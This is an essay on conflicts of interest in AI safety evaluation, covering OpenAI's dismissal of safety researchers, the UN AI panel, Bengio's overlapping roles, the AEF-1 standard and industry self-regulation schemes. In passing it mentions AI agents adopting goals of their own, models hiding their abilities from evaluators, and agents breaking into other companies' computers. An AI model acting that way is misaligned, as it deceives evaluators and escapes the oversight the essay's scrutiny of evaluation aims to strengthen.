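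OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their public letter. In the full statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces, OpenAI denies ever dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns but does not say what the breach was.

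These accounts could both be partly true, since Korbak could have been doing his job when he spoke to METR and still have told it something he was not allowed to share. It would help to know what OpenAI had authorised him to say and what he said. The company may have legal reasons for keeping this private, but without that information outsiders have little basis for accepting or rejecting its version.

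The dismissals could weaken outside evaluation even if OpenAI was right. Employees who do not know which conversation got their colleagues dismissed may say less to evaluators, and the three researchers said former colleagues had already become afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not end the relationship, and signed the new agreement with METR about six weeks later.

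### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to give governments assessments of the evidence about AI. It has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 applicants. Their independence from technology companies was a popular aim during the negotiations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Independence from governments was more controversial. Developing countries wanted governments to help guide the panel, and rich countries strongly opposed this.

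Secretary-General António Guterres said that the members he proposed for the UN's AI panel would serve in a personal capacity, "independent of any government, company, or institution", according to the UN's transcript. SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN* reported that his nominees included Joelle Barral, who leads research and engineering at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a researcher at Microsoft. Members serving in a personal capacity do not take instructions from their employers, but their employers still pay them. Ties to governments are also a concern. Ukraine abstained from the vote on the appointments and alleged that Russia's nominee managed a leading state-owned bank, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

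The panel's first report, in July 2026, did not settle the question. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, pointed out that the report names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. It also contains no declarations of the members' interests. They said that this was not evidence of capture and that they did not doubt the members' integrity. Dignum disclosed that she had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

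Tucker and colleagues also asked where the panel's evidence came from. The panel's report warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. One example is the estimated doubling time for the length of tasks AI agents can complete. The best-known estimate comes from METR. A panel that relies on an evaluator's evidence can therefore have indirect ties to developers even if none of its members has direct ones, although METR's measurement could still be accurate.

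They were also unsure why catastrophic risk received so much more space than existing harms, and noticed that this emphasis matched the research interests of some prominent members. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) makes a related complaint that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it. Neither pattern requires a financial conflict of interest. Experts normally think their own subject is important, and may be right, but a panel with different members might have written a different report.

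On 21 September the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. Four days later, Nafeez Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, which is not the same as admitting bias.

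The brief does not appear to favour OpenAI. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises its findings, which include neglect of basic cybersecurity and the possibility that current training methods lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Some donors and members have warned about loss of control for years, so a critic could instead suspect a bias towards alarm. But the panel separated what had happened from what might happen later, and did not predict a severe loss of control. A critic who suspects bias would need to find a claim in the brief that goes beyond the evidence.

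Other scientific bodies handle members' interests in several ways. The panel's entry below comes from Kahl's *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026), and the others come from Tucker and colleagues.

| Body | What happens to declarations of interests |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone can search them in a public database |
| World Health Organization | It discloses them before meetings and reports |
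| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | A standing committee reviews them in confidence |
| UN panel on AI | The UN assessed them before nomination and agreed recusals where necessary |

The IPCC, which the UN AI panel most resembles, is not especially open about its members' finances. Tucker and colleagues see a more serious problem in governments' line-by-line approval of its summary for policymakers. They could not tell whether governments would have similar power over the AI panel's work. The IPCC does have a permanent committee to deal with conflicts of interest that arise after an expert is appointed. A similar committee would be useful for AI researchers, who can change jobs or acquire shares during a three-year term.

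### The International AI Safety Report and its chair

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the risks of advanced AI, and appointed Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Kahl found that the chair had authority over the report's scope and chose its writers and senior advisers. Giving one scientist these powers protects the text from governments that might want to bargain over every line, as they do at the IPCC, but it also makes the choice of chair very important.

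Reviewers who work for AI companies can correct technical errors, but they can also press for softer wording. Drawing them from several competing companies would not solve this, because the competitors may all dislike the same finding. Readers could better judge the reviewers' influence if they could compare the reviewers' comments with the changes the writers made.

Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, belongs to the EU's scientific panel on AI and chairs the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute. He led one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice. In April 2025 Britain announced that it would give Mila, the research institute he founded, a £720,000 contract for work on the report, without inviting other bids. The government reasoned that the writers had to answer to Bengio and that Mila could employ them. Officials assessed the conflicts of interest, as the law requires,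 but have not published the assessment.

Kahl's clearest example is the Alignment Project, a research fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Bengio joined its advisory board in July 2025. By February 2026 the fund was supporting 60 projects, and Bengio led one of them at LawZero, a non-profit he founded. The grant was worth up to £697,756 over 21 months and went to LawZero, not to him personally. In answer to a question in the House of Lords, the government said the advisory board had no role in choosing which projects to fund. It did not say what interests the members had declared or whether anyone had stepped aside.

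Keeping the board out of those decisions removes the most obvious danger, but advisers who help set a fund's priorities can still make their own kind of research more likely to win. The fund published its first call for proposals on the day it announced the board, so Bengio could have influenced the call only if officials had consulted him beforehand. Kahl complains that each institution may check its own decision without considering how an expert's roles affect one another. He does not accuse Bengio of doing anything wrong.

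Bengio has led both the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel, which also makes any agreement between them weaker confirmation, even if he is right and has no financial interest in the answer. A minister who sees them reach the same conclusion may take it as independent confirmation.

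## Which safeguards work when experts have a stake?

Excluding everyone with a stake in AI would remove many of the people who understand the most capable models. The usual safeguards are instead meant to limit the harm a stake can do, though most of them still reduce the expertise available.

| Safeguard | What it should prevent | What it costs in expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of interests | Readers trusting advice without knowing who gains from it | Very little |
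| Recusal, in which a conflicted expert steps aside | One person's stake deciding an outcome | That person's judgement, often on the subject he or she knows best |
| A cooling-off period between jobs | Advice that pleases a future employer or a past one | People who refuse a post because it would limit their next move |
| A balanced committee | One interest outvoting the rest | Some seats go to people with less technical knowledge |
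| Paid places for civil society | Poorer groups staying away | Little, once newcomers have learned the procedures |
| Pooled or public funding | A developer rewarding or punishing its own evaluator | Little, if the fund can pay what companies pay |

### Disclosure can backfire

Disclosing a conflict of interest takes little effort, but it can make advice worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed this in an experiment with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students estimated the value of the coins after a brief look from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Each had advice from another student who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high.

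Advisers with a reason to be accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Those with a hidden reason to exaggerate suggested about $20, and those whose conflict of interest the experimenters had disclosed suggested about $24. Estimators trusted the last group less, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. As a result, they made less accurate estimates and earned less than estimators who did not know about the conflict.

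The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the estimators to discount their advice. They may also have felt that it was acceptable to exaggerate to someone who had been warned. Either could happen in AI policy, but the advisers were students with no reputation to protect, and an evaluator that publishes under its own name has more to lose.

Disclosure works better when people can still avoid a conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept one, and advisers who would have to disclose it were more likely to decline. A disclosure rule might therefore influence an evaluator that is deciding whether to accept a donation, but do little about shares its staff already own.

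Readers also find it hard to know how much to discount findings from people with a stake. In a 2012 study, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American doctors descriptions of invented drug trials. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company had funded the trial as when the government had, and they discounted rigorous trials as well as weak ones. But Leslie John and colleagues (2019) found that showing a medical journal's peer reviewers the authors' declarations of interest hardly changed the reviewers' ratings. An evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing enough data for others to check its results.

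### Recusal and balanced committees

Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied 221 meetings of committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on drugs. At least one participant disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only about 1% of members stepped aside. Removing the conflicted voters would usually have made the vote less favourable to the drug, but would not have reversed any majority. Recusal would have changed little in these cases, although conflicted members may also have persuaded others during discussion, which the vote counts don't measure.

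The type of tie seems to matter. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) examined the votes of nearly 1,400 members of the same agency's committees. Members without financial ties supported the company seeking approval 52% of the time, compared with 63% for members whose only ties were to that company and 84% for those on its advisory board. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. Companies may choose advisers who already like their products, so money may not explain the whole difference. Still, an AI expert who has worked for several developers may be less of a concern than one whose shares and career are all tied to a single developer.

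Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points to a compromise in the rules of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology. A panel member with a relevant tie may join the debate but may not vote on recommendations affected by that tie. Ties to a competitor of the company whose product is under discussion also count. The panel can therefore use the member's knowledge, though a persuasive member can still change other people's votes. The two associations also require the chair and more than half of the guideline's writers to have no relevant ties.

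Writing in a group may restrain experts who have conflicts of interest. In 2020 Camilla Hansen Nejstgaard and colleagues combined studies of such conflicts in medical advice. Clinical guidelines were 1.26 times as likely to favour a treatment when their authors had conflicts, and advisory committee reports were 1.20 times as likely. Opinion pieces were 2.62 times as likely, but that estimate was so uncertain that there may be no real difference.

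A committee's balance also depends on how its organisers classify members. An open letter on corporate climate standards, *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, warns that overly broad categories can hide the weight of commercial interests. For example, whether JTC 21 has an industry majority depends on whether its consultants count as industry. The letter also asks that industry have no part in choosing the other groups' representatives. Otherwise, a company could fill the academic seats with professors who agree with it.

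### Cooling-off periods

People who hope to work for a company have a reason to please it. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other prospective employers. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who later left for private practice had generally pursued cases more aggressively than their colleagues. This may have shown prospective employers how skilled they were.

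AI evaluators could face either incentive. Finding a serious flaw might impress a developer's safety team and annoy the executives who approve hiring. A cooling-off period would reduce both effects, but in a field with only a few dozen organisations it could also discourage people from becoming evaluators. Paying people while they wait would make that less likely.

When an auditor leaves to join a client, American law puts part of the burden on the accounting firm. The firm may not audit a company if one of the company's top financial executives worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year. A similar rule for AI evaluators would give them a reason to care where their staff go next.

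### Paid places and pooled money

There is little direct evidence on the effects of paying civil society groups to help set technical standards. The closest comparison may be the official advocates whom some American states pay to represent consumers when regulators set electricity prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller (2014) found that regulators allowed utilities lower returns where such advocates existed. This suggests that funded opponents can influence decisions, although states that create an advocate may already be more sympathetic to consumers. These advocates are also full-time professionals, whereas a charity that gets only its travel costs may still have nobody to read the drafts.

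Pooled funding has stronger support, from a randomised trial in India. Polluting factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial with 473 of these factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accuracy.

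Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the legal pollution limit, and the factories responded by polluting less. Because the changes were introduced together, the trial cannot show how much the central fund achieved alone. A second technician could also repeat the pollution measurements, whereas evaluators have no equally simple way to check a claim that a model is not hiding its abilities.

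*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed something similar for AI. Each developer would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund. Koivula and Tlaie calculated that this would be roughly $10 million to $50 million a year for each of the largest companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none became too dependent on one developer.

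If a developer supplies 40% of an evaluator's income, a harsh report puts that income at risk. If five developers instead pay into a common fund that assigns the work, a company that dislikes its report has no contract to cancel. But if all five dislike the same expensive new test, they could together threaten to shrink the fund. A common fund therefore protects an evaluator better from a single developer than from the whole industry. Public funding would avoid this dependence on the industry, although officials can have their own reasons for preferring a particular result.

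### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. Transluce founded and chaired the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*, and METR staff contributed to AEF-1, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Evaluators therefore helped write the test of their own independence. They know better than most how developers restrict access, but they also had a reason to ask questions they could answer comfortably.

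Bak-Coleman compared the standard's clauses with conflict rules in other fields.

| Clause | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Control (2.2) | The developer under evaluation has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | Control by a competitor |
| Disclosure (2.4) | The evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation | Specific questions about shares given to a sibling, or donors' stakes in AI companies |
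| Shareholdings (2.4(3)) | The evaluator discloses equity stakes, including a competitor's | Any ban on such a stake |
| Employment (2.4(5)) | The evaluator states whether its staff on the project also work for the developer or a direct competitor | Recent jobs, past consulting and job offers |

Bak-Coleman discusses METR's assessment of Anthropic before Anthropic's planned stock market listing. An evaluator on the project was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR could still answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. To its credit, METR disclosed the talks in its own report, which Bak-Coleman links to, but disclosure did not remove the evaluator's incentive. US criminal law forbids federal officials to work on a matter that affects a company with which they are negotiating a job. Applying that rule here would have required METR to take only one person off one assessment.

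The employment question does not cover two other cases, both involving past work for OpenAI. A former employee worked on a METR report that evaluated the company, and a former consultant co-wrote a Transluce report that tested one of its models. The scientific journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the 48 months before a paper's submission, a window that would probably have covered both cases. Adding a similar window to AEF-1 would exclude almost no expertise, because both people could have kept working on the evaluations.

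Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from the work. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and a minority stake often gives an investor little control. The heart associations' rule is harder to apply here because evaluations seldom end in a vote. A comparable arrangement would let Goodfire analyse the model while another organisation judged whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough.

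Bak-Coleman concludes that AEF-1 makes evaluations that the industry has clearly captured look independent. His cases support the narrower claim that the checklist misses ties other fields would ask about, but they don't show that any of these evaluators changed a finding. The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts might cover some of these ties, but an evaluator in a hurry is more likely to answer the specific questions than to look for conflicts they don't mention.

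Evaluators depend on developers for access, and a longer checklist would not change that. Companies participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could withdraw partway through for any reason and could redact non-public information. METR explicitly noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication as notice, not for approval, so it kept control of its conclusions. A policy specialist at Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release.

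People involved in the AI Evaluator Forum answered Bak-Coleman's first essay by directing him to the AEF-1 standard. The Forum's open letter in September predates his critique of that standard but partly answers it. The letter says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators, which would rule out control by a competitor as well as by the developer under review. It also calls for funding that continues after unflattering findings. It cites AEF-1 as an example of good terms but accepts that far more work is necessary. It contains no specific rule on job offers or recent employment.

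Regulators could set such requirements themselves. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the EU's AI Office held on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. The workshop imposed no duties, but it is a step towards rules that evaluators don't write themselves.

### The White House accord

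At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a voluntary accord with the Trump administration. It covers internal controls, outside audits and review by an independent committee of each company's board. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

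The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed on dates. Each would form an internal safety team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027, they would also have minimum internal standards for their controls and aim to hold the first board review. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

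Public deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promise. But a company that hires its own auditor has much the same power over that auditor as the Gujarat factories had over theirs before the trial. The company could meet the deadline by hiring a consultancy that also sells the company's products. The accord would be stronger if someone other than the company chose the auditor and an outsider repeated some of the tests.

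### The standards body that AI companies are planning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also been planning a permanent body. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that their talks began before Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for coordination on 12 September. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that the companies were working on a proposal from Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. The proposed body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers.

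In July Hassabis called on the United States to create an organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* quotes him as saying that most of the money would probably have to come from industry, to attract top technical staff and pay for the computing power needed for large-scale tests. This argument for industry funding is reasonable, because a government agency may struggle to match the salaries of people who test frontier models, and a charity may not be able to afford the computers. But developers can fund a body without choosing its leaders or writing its rules.

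Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, had already accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, and said the dispute was about who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with the three companies, so his objection also suits his business. He still identifies a real danger, because the body's rules could favour its founders, as critics fear safety laws will.

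The companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they were going ahead without the government and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). At that point the companies were still considering candidates for chief executive, and nobody had set out what the body could do to a company that broke its rules.

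### Industry schemes with and without a regulator

FINRA would be a misleading model for a body without government oversight. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, and the SEC approves most of its rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. Two other industry schemes with less direct supervision are the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects American nuclear plants, and Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme run by chemical industry associations.

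| | FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care, in its early years | Planned AI body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | Brokers | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies | Mostly developers, in Hassabis's proposal |
| **Government backing** | The SEC supervises it | A separate regulator can close a plant | No agency enforced its codes | None in the September plan |
| **Pressure on members** | Fines and expulsion | Ratings that other chief executives see | Mainly pressure from other members | Not yet clear |

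Even FINRA, with its public records and strong supervisory powers, does not keep every offender out of the industry. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found work in the industry within a year. These figures can't show how much misconduct FINRA prevents, because that would require a comparison with a similar country that had no such regulator.

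Nuclear operators founded INPO in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. They feared that another accident anywhere would hurt every company, which is why Joseph Rees called his 1994 study *Hostages of Each Other*. The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and less than one by 2000. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the government also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators gained experience.

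At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, criticism from the industry's own inspectors had little effect until the government stepped in. INPO had repeatedly criticised the plant's management before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant in 1987, after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a severe report, and the top executives soon left.

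AI companies may be harder to organise in this way. In the 1980s most American nuclear operators sold electricity in separate regions, so they could share safety information without helping a direct competitor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers and staff, and a company that describes a failed safeguard could reveal to its rivals how its model works.

The chemical industry began Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme, in the 1980s, and American companies adopted it after the Bhopal disaster killed thousands of people in India. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a separate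 study, they found that membership made accidents 69.3% less likely.

The difference may arise because an explosion is visible and expensive for the company that causes it, while steady pollution mostly harms other people. An AI industry body might likewise do well at preventing public embarrassments, such as agents breaking into another company's computers. It might do less about risks that are harder to see or fall mainly on outsiders, such as discrimination.

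INPO and FINRA both rely on industry money, so Hassabis's funding plan does not by itself mean the new body will fail. Government backing seems to matter more, and it could also address part of Gomez's complaint. The law governing FINRA prohibits rules that burden competition unnecessarily, and the SEC can reject a rule that does. Under the September plan, Cohere would have no equivalent agency to appeal to.
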